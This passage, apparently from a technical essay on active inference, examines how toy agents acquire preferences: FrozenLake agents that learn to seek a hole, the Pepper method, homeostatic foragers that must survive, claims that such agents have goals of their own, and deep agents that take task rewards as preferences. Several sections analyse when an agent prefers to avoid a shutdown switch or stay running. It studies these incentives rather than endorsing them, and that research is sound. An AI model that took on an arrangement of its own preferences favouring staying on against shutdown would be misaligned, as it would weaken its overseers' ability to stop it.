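| 100 | −100 | −10 | 99.58 | 3.00 |

A preference for the Frisbee alone is enough to keep the agent out of the hole. The agent scored 99.50 when the hole was rated the same as ordinary ice, and only 0.02 more when the hole carried a penalty of 100. One blind guess in the first of 100 episodes would also give an expected score of 99.50, so the agent without a preference against the hole fell into it about as rarely as possible. Its avoidance is instrumental, like that of the agent that stayed on to see cue 1, because falling in would prevent it from getting the Frisbee.

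When the designers penalised the hole and gave no reward for the Frisbee, the agent avoided both squares until its time ran out. It never learned which square had the hole, because the only way to learn was to risk falling in. It is the only active inference agent in the table that behaves as though it wants to keep running, and it does so because of the penalty its designers chose and because it doesn't know the layout.

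The margin was probably small. Sajid and colleagues treat a reward of −100 as a preference of $-\ln 5$, or −1.609 nats. An even chance of that outcome carries an expected penalty of 0.805 nats per step, only 0.11 more than the value of the information. By this arithmetic, the agent would have gone to look if the penalty had been weaker than 1.386 nats.

The fifth row is odd because the agent's preferences penalise every step on the ice but not being in the hole. The agent still went to the Frisbee, which it preferred to both. If the Frisbee had been out of reach, the same preferences would have favoured jumping into the hole.

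### Letting the agent learn its preferences

In all these runs C stayed fixed. Sajid and colleagues next let the agent learn it with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over other probability distributions. It has one positive number for each possible outcome, and these numbers work like counts. If $c_o$ is the count for outcome $o$, the expected preference for that outcome is

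$$P_C(o) = \frac{c_o}{\sum_{o'} c_{o'}}.$$

Each time the agent observes an outcome, it adds to that outcome's count. All the counts for C start at 1, so the agent's preferences are flat at first. The counts for A start at 5. The agent keeps separate preference counts for each time step, so it can learn to prefer a neutral score at step 2 and a negative one at step 4.

pymdp uses this kind of counting to learn A and B, where the counts approach the true frequencies as the agent gains experience. C has no true frequencies, so the same rule leads the agent to prefer whatever it has observed most often.

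Sajid and colleagues introduced the learning in stages. In 15 simulations, the agent had no preferences and learned only A. It explored efficiently, without revisiting squares, and took new routes in later episodes. In the first episode of their example, curiosity led it from square 1 through 2 and 3 to 6, an absorbing state that it could not leave, in the minimum of three moves.

In the next experiment, which Sajid and colleagues ran ten times, the agent learned only its preferences. Some agents developed a preference for the hole and others for the Frisbee. They give an example of each but do not report how many agents developed each preference. They attribute the preference for the hole to agents coming across it first and, with no negative preference to keep them away, repeatedly ending up in it.

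One episode can be enough to make the agent seek the hole. Suppose it falls in during its first episode, which raises its count for a negative score at step 4 from 1 to 2. The counts for positive and neutral scores stay at 1. The agent's preference for the hole over the Frisbee at that step is then $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. At the precision used in the "off" example, this difference makes a plan to enter the hole 65,536 times as probable as an otherwise equal plan to get the Frisbee. The agent will almost certainly fall in again, which raises the count further. If it had found the Frisbee first, the same process would have made it seek the Frisbee.

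Later experience cannot easily correct this, because the agent no longer visits the other square. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) describes the same problem for counts that represent facts about the world, where beliefs become harder to change as the counts grow, unless the designer adds some form of forgetting.

In a last experiment, also with ten runs, the agent learned A and C together. At first every square attracted it because it had something to learn there. As it became more certain of its preferences it explored less, and after five trials it went straight to the hole. (Sajid and colleagues also describe the preferences from this experiment as favouring goal squares, so it is not clear which outcome their example shows.)

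### Do learned preferences keep an agent viable?

Sajid and colleagues argue that an agent can learn which outcomes it can achieve, and that these outcomes "underwrite the agent's viability" because they are achievable. They also state that the ultimate goal in active inference is to maintain a coherent phenotype (roughly, to remain the same kind of creature) and persist over time, and that hole-seeking agents achieve this.

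But an achievable outcome can also be fatal. The hole seeker persists only in the sense that it does the same thing in every episode, and it can do that only because the program puts it back on square 1. If the first fall had ended the agent for good, it could not have acted on the preference it learned. Sajid and colleagues explicitly count an agent as successful if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and maintains it. The hole seekers meet that standard, which does not require the agent to stay in operation.

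A defender could reply that animals collect no observations after death, so all their counts come from being alive. This argument is better, and it partly works. Suppose the agent from the "off" example starts with counts of 1 for cue 1, cue 2 and "off", and uses the same counts at every time step. After it spends 20 steps in a room that displays cue 1, the count for cue 1 is 21, and the agent prefers cue 1 to "off" by $\ln 21 = 3.04$ nats. It will now avoid the switch, even though nobody gave it a preference for staying on.

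However, the agent is just as averse to cue 2, which is harmless. It avoids being off because it has never been off, and it would avoid a better room for the same reason. The result also depends on what the program records after the agent is switched off. If the agent presses the switch and the program keeps recording an observation of "off" at each step for 30 steps, the count for "off" reaches 31. The agent then prefers being off to seeing cue 1 by 0.39 nats. A counting rule favours absorbing states because an agent that enters one observes nothing else. In the preference-learning runs on the lake, an agent in the hole also kept observing the same outcome until the 15 moves were over.

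### Pepper

The lake agents learned preferences over three possible scores in a world of nine squares. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues applied the same counting rule to agents that learn from images and called the mechanism Pepper (*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, 2021).

The agent first learns a world model, a neural network that compresses images into hidden states and predicts how those states will change. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues then freeze the network and let the agent learn only its preferences, starting from counts of 1. In each episode the agent plans up to 15 steps ahead and acts to minimise expected free energy. When the episode ends, it updates the counts with what it encountered, and the new preferences guide the next episode. Because the network no longer changes, the researchers can attribute changes in behaviour to the preferences.

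An agent can learn preferences over hidden states or over "reward" observations, which only label the kind of tile the agent is on. The experimenters removed the usual bonus for reaching the goal and the penalty for entering a hole.

One of the two test worlds was a 16-by-16 version of FrozenLake, where ten agents had 50 episodes of 50 steps each. When the map stayed the same, agents that learned preferences over hidden states kept to a small patch of the lake. In one example agent, the counts accumulated on just one of 64 state categories. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues call this self-evidencing, meaning that the agent keeps seeing similar things and becomes more confident that it prefers them.

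In other runs the map changed every 40, 20 or 10 steps, or at every step. Exploration, measured by how far apart an agent's routes were in different episodes, was greatest when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, the agents went back to repeating themselves. They had learned to prefer two locations and went directly to one of them, depending on where they started.

It is hard to say how much of the extra exploration came from uncertain preferences. Agents on the fixed map always started in the same place, while those on changing maps started somewhere new each episode, which alone would tend to spread out their routes. Agents that could not learn preferences also explored more when the map changed.

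Agents that learned preferences over reward observations mostly came to favour neutral tiles. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues attribute this to the large share of the map these tiles cover. Agents using the same counting rule would presumably have come to favour holes if the map had consisted mostly of holes.

The second world, TileWorld, was a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. The agents saw it as 32 by 32 pixel images. The experimenters kept changing the floor, and the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls. Those that started beside a wall did not move.

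Nothing in Pepper favours survival over familiarity. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues present predictable states as necessary for survival, but an animal that only looked at a wall would be in a predictable state and still starve. Their experiments do not separate survival from familiarity. Nothing in the room can harm an agent, and the results for the lake cover how widely the agents moved and how certain their preferences were, but not how often they entered holes.

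Forgetting makes the preferences less rigid. In a variant of Pepper, five agents on the lake kept only the preferences from a window of five episodes. On a fixed map, an agent could gradually shift its preference from one state category to another. The agents explored more consistently as a result, but their preferences still came from what they had recently encountered.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues acknowledge that learned preferences leave the designer with little control. They regard a reward function as the only clear way for a designer to tell an agent what to do, and Pepper removes it. They therefore advise against using Pepper where people need to control an agent's behaviour, as with autonomous vehicles, unless the agent acquires precise preferences under supervision.

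### Preferences in more recent agents

These experiments are now several years old, and few later agents seem to have adopted the method. In 2025, Torresan and colleagues wrote that the question of how to specify preferences had received "hardly any attention". *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) describes a system with preferences still written by hand. Its designers wanted a beam to bend, so they scored each level of sensor signal 1 nat above the level below it.

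In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly et al. (2026) reweighted the preferences of an agent with hunger and thirst as it ran. The agent did not learn these preferences, but it did learn A by counting. The share of possible internal need levels it visited was about 7 to 12 percentage points smaller than for an agent whose preferences stayed uniform. It learned slightly more about the levels it visited, but its model was worse over the whole range. Preferences can therefore limit what an agent learns about the world even when the agent does not learn the preferences.

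## A foraging agent with three lethal needs

In October 2026, Grimbly et al. described an agent whose task is to survive. It has a simulated body with three needs and dies if the supply for any one of them runs out. By contrast, an agent that fell into the hole on the frozen lake lost one episode and began the next with its memory intact. Grimbly et al. tested two ways of helping their agent stay alive: improving its information about its body and adjusting its preferences to its needs.

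All versions of the agent have preferences, so the study can't show whether it would survive without any. But Grimbly et al. publish most of the numbers the agent uses to stay alive, along with the rules that use them. Several of the same researchers argue elsewhere that their agent has goals of its own, and readers can judge that claim more easily with these details.

### A body on a grid

The world is a six-by-six grid with one food tile and one water tile, neither of which runs out. The agent's hunger and thirst levels, which are high when its body is well supplied, have a maximum of 10 and fall by one at every step. Eating restores the hunger level, and each drink restores a third of the thirst range. Drinking is risky because the water submerges the agent, which then loses two of its six levels of oxygen per step. Oxygen recovers only on land, so three drinks in a row would restore the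 whole thirst range but use up a full supply of oxygen. An episode lasts 120 steps unless the agent dies first.

The agent knows the map, its own position, the effects of its moves and how its body changes over time, but it can't observe its need levels directly. Each need produces a signal that has six possible values and is sometimes wrong. The agent learns how these signals relate to the levels by keeping counts. At every step, it scores every three-step plan by its expected free energy.

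The hidden states in the agent's model are its position, its three need levels and a context that stays the same throughout the study. Grimbly et al. list no state for being dead, so in the model a hunger level of zero is the lowest value on a scale. The rule that ends the episode at zero is part of the simulator.

### Sharper signals and changing preferences

The first intervention changes the reliability of the body signals, which Grimbly et al. call precision. At baseline, each signal is right 65 percent of the time. With precision routing, the need the agent believes is closest to its lethal boundary gets a signal that is right 90 percent of the time, and the signals for the other two drop to 52.5 percent, so the total stays the same. The change affects both the signals the simulated body sends and the A array the agent uses to interpret them.

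At every step, the second intervention, preference reweighting, rewrites the part of C that scores what the agent finds on a tile. Food scores 15 minus the agent's estimate of its hunger level, water scores 15 minus its estimate of its thirst level, and an empty tile scores −1. With hunger at 4 and thirst at 9, food scores 11 and water 6, so the agent prefers food to water by 5 nats. The levels never exceed 10, so food and water always score at least 5. Even with both levels full, the agent prefers food and water to an empty tile by 6 nats.

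If the estimated hunger level falls below 1, the rule gives water and empty tiles a score of −500, which leaves food as the only attractive outcome. A thirst level below 1 does the same for water. The penalty is much larger than the other scores, but it probably comes too late to have much effect, because the hunger level falls by one per step and an agent whose estimated level is below 1 has almost no time left. Grimbly et al. varied the penalty over two orders of magnitude, and also removed its threshold, without changing the main pattern in their first experiment.

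When hunger and thirst are both below 1, the published rule gives food, water and empty tiles the same score of −500. Poison, which is also in the program's list of outcomes, keeps its score of −4, so it would become the agent's most preferred outcome by 496 nats. This did not affect the results, because the grid contains no poison and the two needs never became critical together, but it means the scores favour survival only in situations where the designers got the rule right.

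Grimbly et al. therefore made four separate decisions that affect how long the agent lives: they wrote the death rule, set the reliability of the body signals, chose the scores in C and wrote the rule that rewrites those scores. (Their supplement does not list the fixed scores for food and water that the baseline agent uses.) None of these decisions follows from the others. For example, running out of oxygen is fatal, but preference reweighting has no score that rises as oxygen falls, because there is no oxygen tile for the agent to seek. When the agent is thirsty, the rule raises the score for the water tile, where the agent can drown.

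### How long the agents lived

The first experiment used eleven grid layouts, with eight random seeds per layout and 20 episodes per run. The table gives the average share of the episode that each version survived. The intervals are for each version's difference from the baseline.

| Version | Share survived | Steps out of 120 | Difference from baseline, 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 0.56 | 67 | |
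| Preference reweighting | 0.67 | 80 | −0.06 to 0.27 |
| Precision routing | 0.83 | 100 | 0.12 to 0.44 |
| Both | 0.94 | 113 | 0.18 to 0.56 |

Precision routing clearly helped, both alone and in combination. The effect of preference reweighting alone is uncertain because its interval includes both a small loss and a sizeable gain. Grimbly et al. divided the layouts after seeing the results and found that reweighting raised survival by 0.36 on the five where the baseline agent did worst and lowered it by 0.11 on the other six. They suggested that reweighting commits the agent too strongly to one need, which helps an agent that is failing but harms one that is coping. Errors in the agent's estimates of its bodily levels don't explain the pattern, because survival on every layout was the same when the rule used the true levels.

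Grimbly et al. then tested this idea on 72 further layouts. They fixed the design and analysis before looking at the results, and used separate runs of the baseline agent to sort the layouts into 24 hard, 24 middling and 24 easy ones. In the main test, they found no survival benefit from reweighting on the hard layouts. The average effect was −0.008, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.016.

Contrary to the prediction, reweighting raised survival more on the easy layouts (by 0.190) than on the middling ones (by 0.059). Over all 72 layouts, the average gain was 0.080, with an interval from 0.046 to 0.118. Precision routing also raised survival on average, with an interval from 0.076 to 0.147, and the two together raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects. These were secondary analyses, so they are weaker evidence for the value of changing preferences than a positive main result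 would have been.

The planning horizon may explain why nothing happened on the hard layouts. In the runs used to sort the layouts, 51 of the 72 had the same baseline survival of 0.083, or 10 steps out of 120, which is exactly how long a full supply of food or water lasts. On these layouts the baseline agent apparently died because it never reached the food or never reached the water. Grimbly et al. broke the ties mainly by distance, so the hard group probably consists of the most remote of these layouts. No plan reaches a tile more than three steps away, so raising that tile's score does not affect which plan the agent chooses. For the same reason, the agent in the "off" example was indifferent to being switched off when its preferred cue lay beyond its horizon.

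Preference reweighting made the agent more cautious in one respect. Grimbly et al. measured how far the most endangered need was from its lethal boundary, as a fraction of that need's range. In the first experiment, reweighting increased this margin by 0.05 and combining it with precision routing increased it by 0.11, while precision routing alone had no clear effect. The rule that widens the margin raises the score of food by one nat for each level of hunger lost, though an observer might take the result as evidence of a stronger will to live.

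The comparison lacks an obvious condition, an agent with flat preferences. Such an agent would still seek information, as all four versions do, but information gain depends on how uncertain the agent is about its need levels, not on whether they are high or low. It would value being nearly starved as much as being full if both states gave equally informative signals. Seeking information could even discourage eating, because a meal returns hunger to a level the agent can predict.

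### Where the design came from

Grimbly et al. cite earlier work by Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) and Tschantz and colleagues (2022) for the practice of encoding desirable bodily states as prior preferences. A target for such a state, like the body temperature of 37 degrees mentioned above, is called a homeostatic set point. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) describes an agent with two needs, energy and "socialness". Its designers initially set both targets at 0.7, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero.

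The reinforcement learning agents in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) also have several internal variables to keep near set points as they move around a grid. In work of this kind, reward usually comes from reducing a bodily deficit. The designer specifies the desired state of the body in both active inference and reinforcement learning, but the two differ in how the program turns that state into a score for an action.

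*Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023) uses a close precursor of preference reweighting. Its agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid with food, water and a place to sleep, whose locations change with the seasons. The agent can't observe the season directly, but it can find out by visiting a hill in the middle of the grid. A timer for each need counts the steps since the agent last obtained that resource, and this count is the resource's score. An empty tile scores −1. If the agent goes more than 22 steps without food, 20 without water or 25 without sleep, every outcome scores −500 and the trial ends.

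Hodson and colleagues compare this ending to "death", but let the agent carry what it has learned into the next trial. They chose the time limits by judgement. With longer limits, an agent could have waited in one spot until the season with a known resource returned. They considered this intelligent but unhelpful for their experiment, so they ruled out a good way of surviving by setting shorter limits, which made the agent's life more precarious.

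The penalty of −500 also works more like a reward than a preference distribution. It applies to every outcome, so it cancels in the softmax. The penalty can deter the agent only if its planner compares the raw scores of plans that lead to death with those of plans that don't. Hodson and colleagues call the procedure that sets the scores a "multi-objective reward function".

Their comparison with reinforcement learning helps separate the effect of the scores from the effect of curiosity. They gave the same scores to two active inference agents and to a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent with the same kind of search. One of the active inference agents could also consider how its model would improve as it carried out a plan. When the agents had to learn where the resources were, this agent survived for about 41 steps halfway through the main learning phase, compared with 38 for the other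 active inference agent and 30 for the reinforcement learning agent. An agent that found no water would have died after about 20 steps.

Curiosity therefore helped the agents survive in a world they didn't know, although it was a disadvantage at first. In the first five trials, the reinforcement learning agent did slightly better because the others spent more time on the hill. It also did better than the simpler active inference agent when both knew the world completely. Hodson and colleagues think information gain was probably responsible, since it kept drawing the active inference agent to the hill. A persistence term should not make an agent die sooner once it understands its surroundings.

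In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (August 2026), Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues changed the forager's preferences in a later version, so that it preferred signals that its body was almost full. This is an explicit preference for survival, or at least for good condition. The agent also had precision routing, which gave the most urgent need a sharper signal. Routing raised the share of 60-step episodes the agent survived from 0.199 to 0.414. Survival fell below the baseline when the least urgent need got the sharper signal instead.

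Grimbly and colleagues switched off information gain in these runs, according to their supplement, so the August agent would have moved at random if its preferences had been flat. All of its survival, including the part that came from better signals, therefore depended on C.

A further experiment supports this. Grimbly and colleagues let the August agent use the sharper signals to update its beliefs but not to score its plans. When the agent's initial model of the signals was hard to revise, average survival after the first few episodes fell from 0.905 to 0.023. At the normal setting, it fell by 20 percentage points. Knowing more about its needs helped the agent mainly when its planner used that knowledge to compare predicted outcomes with preferred ones.

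In the August version, running out of air was not fatal, but the agent still had a preference against it, which made it less inclined to stay in the water. In the October version, Grimbly et al. made the loss of oxygen fatal, but their rule for reweighting the agent's preferences left oxygen out.

The layouts also limited survival, whatever the agent preferred. In the August simulator, a body with full reserves lasted five steps without food or water. On the hardest layouts, one of the resources was six steps from the start, and no agent survived. On another layout, lengthening the plans from three steps to four let the baseline agent survive, at least when it already had a correct model of the world. Grimbly and colleagues treat this as an illustration because the runs with longer plans used only one random seed.

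### Whose goals are they?

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist and co-author of all these foraging papers, makes a much stronger claim for this line of agents. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) ask how one could tell whether an artificial agent has feelings. Their agent has three needs that it must meet to "survive", and they cite Hodson and colleagues for an early version of it. They say it has "endogenous goals", a term they take from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, and something at stake. They argue that a language model's mistakes have no consequences for its survival, whereas their agent moves closer to its own oblivion if it is wrong about its needs.

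Solms and colleagues also describe the agent, seen from outside, as maintaining a "pre-programmed preference distribution", and they see no conflict between this and endogenous goals. They consider the objection that the agent's apparent feelings are only the result of a reward signal that somebody programmed. They reply that evolution programmed the mechanism behind human behaviour, so it is unreasonable to demand that an artificial mechanism be free of programming. This reply is about consciousness, but it applies just as well to goals.

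A goal can be endogenous in two senses. It can be part of the agent and guide what the agent does, as the scores in C do. A language model that answers whatever question it receives may have no such goal. A goal can also be endogenous because the agent's own activity produced it, which isn't true of the scores in the foraging papers. In the preference-reweighting agent, the body's activity changes the scores from one step to the next, but only through a formula that Grimbly et al. wrote. If they reversed the sign of the deficit, the agent would become less interested in food as it starved.

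Solms and colleagues say the agent tries to increase its confidence in the hypothesis that it will survive. The published foragers have no variable for that hypothesis, and whether good scores mean a long life depends on how the designers set C. Solms and colleagues say their current system is more elaborate than the minimal version they discuss, so it may represent survival more directly. Even then, the hypothesis would need a high preference score before it could guide a plan.

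Solms and colleagues propose a test based on the finding that animals return to a place where they have received cocaine, although the drug doesn't meet any need for food. They predict that their agent would also keep returning to a place if the signals there used to accompany relief from a need but no longer did. The agent would infer that its situation was improving until its needs grew enough to outweigh the misleading signals. If they are right, the agent would seek the observations it prefers even while its body declined.

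#### Programmers and evolution

The comparison with evolution is a good answer to the objection that a programmed goal can't belong to the agent. No animal chose to find suffocation unpleasant. If goals that came from outside couldn't belong to an agent, animals would have no goals of their own either.

But evolution and designers select preferences differently. An animal that sought suffocation would leave few descendants, so the preferences of living animals have long been compatible with survival and reproduction. Hodson and colleagues could choose the foragers' numbers for other reasons. They set the time limits to make the experiment informative, and their program would still have run if they had given food a score of −500. One can therefore predict a good deal about an unfamiliar animal's preferences from the fact that it exists, but very little about an unfamiliar program's.

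The difference is partly one of degree, because researchers also apply a mild form of selection when they discard settings that make their agents die too soon to be interesting. Solms and colleagues say that evolution depends on it being good to survive and reproduce and bad to die. But when survival and reproduction conflict, reproduction determines which preferences spread. Pacific salmon, for example, have preferences that take them upstream to spawn, even though they die afterward.

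#### What a simulated agent has to lose

A critic can accept everything Solms and colleagues say about programming and still doubt that their agent has anything at stake. Starvation stops the process that maintained an animal's brain and preferences, but when the forager starves, a loop ends and the program starts another episode. In the August experiment, a run contained 100 episodes on one layout, and the agent kept learning throughout. The computer that holds C gets the same supply of electricity whether the hunger level is 10 or zero.

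Seth has defended biological naturalism, which ties consciousness to the properties of living things. Solms and colleagues quote him as allowing that physically embodied robots could have real needs for energy and structural integrity, and so a real, non-biological form of homeostasis, which they regard as a concession. He makes an exception for autopoiesis, the process by which a living system produces its own parts, but they cite a 2013 simulation by Friston as proof that engineers can produce that too. However, Seth's remark is about physical robots, and the agent that Solms and colleagues describe has a simulated body in a virtual environment.

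Seth does not oppose simulating these processes. He co-authored the Tschantz et al. paper that Grimbly et al. cite, and he announced it in *simulating interoceptive inference*. A researcher can use a simulation to study how an organism regulates its body without thinking that the simulation has a body to lose.

Solms and colleagues could reply that the agent can't tell the difference. Its only contact with its body and the world is the list of observations it receives from the simulator and the action it returns. They make a similar point about brains, which also have to infer the state of the body from limited signals. If a real battery and a simulated one sent the same signals, the same agent would act in the same way. This is true, so behaviour can't settle the dispute. But whether something is at stake depends on what happens to the agent when it fails, and that differs between the two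 cases even if the agent's beliefs are the same.

The claims about goals and stakes are therefore separate. Suppose Grimbly et al. put their program in a robot that had to find a charger, with no backup of what it had learned. Running out of power would have real consequences for the system, but its preferences would still be numbers that its designers had typed in. Conversely, a simulated agent could have preferences that nobody chose, but its death would still be only simulated.

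### Preferences produced by simulated selection

One way to get that second combination would be to set the scores by selection. A programmer could start with many copies of the forager, give each a random C, and run them all. The program would then copy the agents that lived longest, with small random changes to their scores, and repeat the process. After enough generations, most agents would presumably have high scores for food and water. They would have these scores because earlier agents with different scores had died, without anyone having entered them.

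This would remove the strongest objection to the comparison with evolution, since the preferences would have passed the same kind of test as an animal's. But the programmer would still write the rules for death and copying. If the program copied the agents that died soonest, the same procedure would produce preferences for starving. A defender could answer that animals didn't choose the laws of physics or the conditions in which they evolved either. However, a programmer can select for any outcome, whereas in nature an organism has to survive long enough to reproduce.

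Selection would also leave much of C undetermined. Suppose the agent from the "off" example is in the room whose cue it already knows and draws its plans at random according to their probabilities, with a precision of 16. If "off" scores 1 nat below the cue, the chance that the agent switches itself off within 120 steps is less than one in 70,000. Lowering the score to −500 would barely improve its chance of staying on. Selection for staying on would therefore push the score for "off" below zero but have almost no effect after that, leaving the final value largely to chance. An agent that ended up at −1 would accept being switched off in exchange for any other outcome worth slightly more than 1 nat, while one at −500 would give up almost anything to stay on.

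The evolved agent, like the hand-written foragers, would still avoid death only because of the preference scores in its C. Selection would have supplied those scores instead of a programmer. Whether the agent had anything to lose would still depend on what happened to it when the episode ended.

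## Deep active inference agents that use a task's reward as their preference

The foragers' designers could score food and water by hand because their agents had only a few possible observations. An agent that plays a video game from the screen has far too many to score this way. Each frame of the games in *AXIOM* (2025), which presents a game-playing agent, has 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 values in total. A C array would need a score for every possible combination of these values. Researchers who wanted active inference agents to process images or control robots mostly replaced the arrays with neural networks, and many took the agent's preferences from the task's existing reward.

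### From arrays to networks

Mazzaglia and colleagues describe the usual design. An encoder network takes an observation and outputs a probability distribution over hidden states, usually a Gaussian. A decoder network predicts an observation from a hidden state, as A does. A transition network predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the action, as B does. The designer no longer decides what the hidden states represent. The networks learn this during training, and a single number in a hidden state may not correspond to anything a person could name.

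The agent records its observations and actions and trains all three networks on them by minimising variational free energy. For one step, the loss is

$$F = D_{KL}\big[q(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,o_{t+1})\,\|\,p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(o_{t+1}|s_{t+1})\big].$$

The first term is small if the transition network predicted the state that the encoder infers after the new observation arrives. The second term lowers the loss if the decoder can reproduce that observation. Neither term includes preferences, just as C was not used in learning A and B.

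pymdp can score every plan up to a short horizon, but a robot with continuous controls has infinitely many plans, so the planner has to sample them. In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020), the agent starts each decision with 700 random sequences of 30 actions. It predicts and scores the outcome of each, keeps the best 70, draws new sequences that resemble those, and continues for seven rounds. It then carries out the first action of the resulting plan and plans again. The score is also an estimate. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes simulating several futures under the same plan and averaging their expected free energies. Other agents train a network that outputs an action directly, or use such a network to guide a tree search.

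To estimate information gain, Tschantz and colleagues train several transition networks on different parts of the data. The agent has little to learn from a plan if the networks all predict the same outcome, and more to learn if each confidently predicts a different one, because trying the plan would show which prediction is right.

An agent built this way can fail to learn that death is permanent. The designer of a pymdp agent can specify in B that a state is permanent, but a transition network learns only from recorded steps, and if episodes stop at death, no recorded step begins there. A planner that always looks 30 steps ahead will still use the networks to predict steps after death, with no data to base those predictions on. The predictions may continue to differ because the agent can never collect that data, so the estimated information gain of a fatal plan might never fade. In the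 array models, by contrast, an absorbing state had no information gain if the agent knew its transitions.

### Writing a goal for a camera

The simplest way to give such an agent a goal would be to show it a picture of the desired result. Mazzaglia and colleagues note that designers of active inference agents have rarely done this because preferences over large observations are hard to match.

When an agent's goal is an image, the penalty for not matching it is often computed by treating each pixel as an independent Gaussian. With a variance of 1, the penalty is half the sum of the squared differences in brightness. Suppose the goal image has 10,000 pixels and shows a small object on a table. If the object is missing, 16 pixels are wrong by 0.5 each and the penalty is 2 nats. If a cloud darkens the whole room by 0.05, the penalty is 12.5 nats, so the agent could reduce the penalty more by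 turning on a lamp than by fetching the object. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe a similar problem in training, where a decoder can reproduce the texture of a wall and ignore something small that matters.

Alternatively, the designer can express the preference in hidden states by passing the snapshot through the encoder and using the resulting state as the target. Researchers have done this with both simulated and real robots. But the encoder has to exist before the designer can specify the goal, and the target contains only what the encoder retained. Preferences can also come from the agent's own experience, as on the frozen lake, or from expert demonstrations.

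The remaining option in the survey is to use rewards. The environment already scores how well the agent is doing, so the designer treats that score as one more observation and gives high scores a high preferred probability. Torresan and colleagues say this is common practice when researchers run active inference agents in reinforcement learning environments. Using rewards avoids the problem of pixels only because someone has already decided what deserves a reward. Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that it works well only in well-engineered environments.

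The conversion can also change the goal. In one version, the probability that a step counts as "optimal" is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward. This is a valid probability only if $r$ is never above zero, so the designer may first have to subtract a constant from every reward. If the planner stops adding up rewards at death, the subtraction creates the same incentive to die early as in the "off" example.

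### Where the early agents got their goals

In the mountain car task, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. In *Deep Active Inference*, Kai Ueltzhöffer (2018) wrote the goal into the model's hidden states as an expectation that the car would be there, and his agent learned to make this expectation come true. He chose the destination himself, as Heins chose a square in the pymdp tutorial.

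Tschantz and colleagues did not give their agent a destination. Their environment returns a reward of 1 when the car reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and the agent prefers a reward of 1. More precisely, its preference is a Gaussian with a variance of 1, centred on the highest reward available in the task. A separate network predicts the reward $\hat r$ for each state, also as a Gaussian with a variance of 1. The part of the score that contains the preference then simplifies to

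$$D_{KL}\big[\mathcal N(\hat r,1)\,\|\,\mathcal N(r_{\max},1)\big] = \tfrac12\,(r_{\max}-\hat r)^2.$$

The penalty is 0.5 nats for each step away from the goal and zero for a step at the goal, so the preference can make a difference of at most 15 nats over a 30-step plan.

The agent drove to the goal in its first episode and kept doing so. A copy with the same preference but no information gain usually failed, staying in the part of the valley that random actions can reach. Until an agent finds a reward, its model has no basis for predicting where one is, so the preference can't guide its actions. Information gain made less difference in a second task, catching a ball in a cup, because random actions succeed often enough there. All the agents mastered it in about 20 episodes.

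Two other early agents took their preferences from rewards. Fountas, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Active Inference Agents Using Monte-Carlo Methods*, combined a tree search with a network that proposes actions. Their agent could navigate to rewards in a simulated arena even when its view was temporarily blocked. Beren Millidge (2020), in *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients*, trained a network to choose actions directly, and his agent scored about as well as common reinforcement learning agents.

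One of Millidge's tasks was CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The task gives one point for every step the pole stays up and ends the episode when it falls, so the task's designer directly rewarded making the episode last longer.

CartPole also shows how a different conversion could remove that incentive. Suppose a designer gave the agent the Gaussian preference that Tschantz and colleagues used. Each step with the pole up earns the highest reward, 1, so it carries no penalty. Consider a 30-step plan that drops the pole after ten steps. If the planner counts the other 20 steps as having a reward of zero, the plan's total penalty is 10 nats and the agent avoids it. If the planner stops adding penalties when the pole falls, the total is zero, and the preference no longer favours keeping the pole up. In either case, an ordinary reward maximiser would count the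 plan as 20 points worse than keeping the pole up throughout.

### AXIOM

Conor Heins, who wrote the pymdp tutorials, also helped design AXIOM, an agent that learns to play simple games from the screen in 10,000 steps, or about half an hour on one graphics processor. It uses four mixture models instead of neural networks. A mixture model describes data as coming from clusters, and these models add a new cluster when the existing ones fit new data badly. The first model groups pixels into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types. The third contains simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth uses an object's position, its nearest neighbour and the agent's action to predict which motion comes next and what reward will follow.

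AXIOM receives the reward as an input separate from the image. The agent learns which events bring points, and in one game it learned to expect a punishment at the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball. But the games' designers decided that the player should lose points for a miss.

The preference should enter when the agent compares plans. According to the planning procedure that *AXIOM* gives in pseudocode, the score of a plan is

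$$\sum_{\tau} \gamma^{\tau}\big(\hat r_\tau + \lambda\, \mathrm{IG}_\tau\big),$$

where $\hat r_\tau$ is the predicted reward, $\mathrm{IG}_\tau$ is the information gain, $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later steps count slightly less, and $\lambda = 0.1$. One point of reward is therefore worth as much as 10 nats of information. This formula contains no distribution over preferred outcomes. It is a reward total with a bonus for curiosity, and the designers chose the size of the bonus.

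The main text of *AXIOM* gives a different formula, in which the "utility" of a plan is the log probability of the reward under the agent's own model. An agent that followed this formula literally would seek predictable rewards, including punishments it was sure to receive. The signs in the two formulas are also inconsistent with the surrounding text, and the pseudocode as printed would keep the lowest-scoring plans. The agent's scores rise, however, which suggests that the program maximises predicted reward.

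AXIOM's designers ran it ten times on each of ten games and compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two reinforcement learning agents that learn from relatively little experience. They also ran a version of AXIOM without information gain. The table gives the average total reward.

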